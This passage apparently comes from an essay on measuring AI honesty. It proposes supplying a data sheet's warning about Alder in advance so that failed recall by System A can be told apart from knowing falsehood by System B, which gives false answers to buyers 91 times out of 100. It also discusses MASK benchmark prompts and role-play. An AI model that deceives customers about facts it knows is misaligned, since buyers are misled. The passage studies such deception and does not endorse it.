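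The shop may learn more by supplying the missing fact before the system answers than by questioning it afterwards. It could put the data sheet's warning about Alder at the top of each conversation and repeat the direct question 100 times with buyers. If System A has been failing to recall the warning when asked, its count of 94 should fall almost to zero. System B already has the fact available, so its count of 91 should hardly change. Some MASK prompts also state the relevant facts privately to the model, so failed recall is a poor explanation for false answers to them. But in one of these, the secret service prompt, the model may still only be playing a part.
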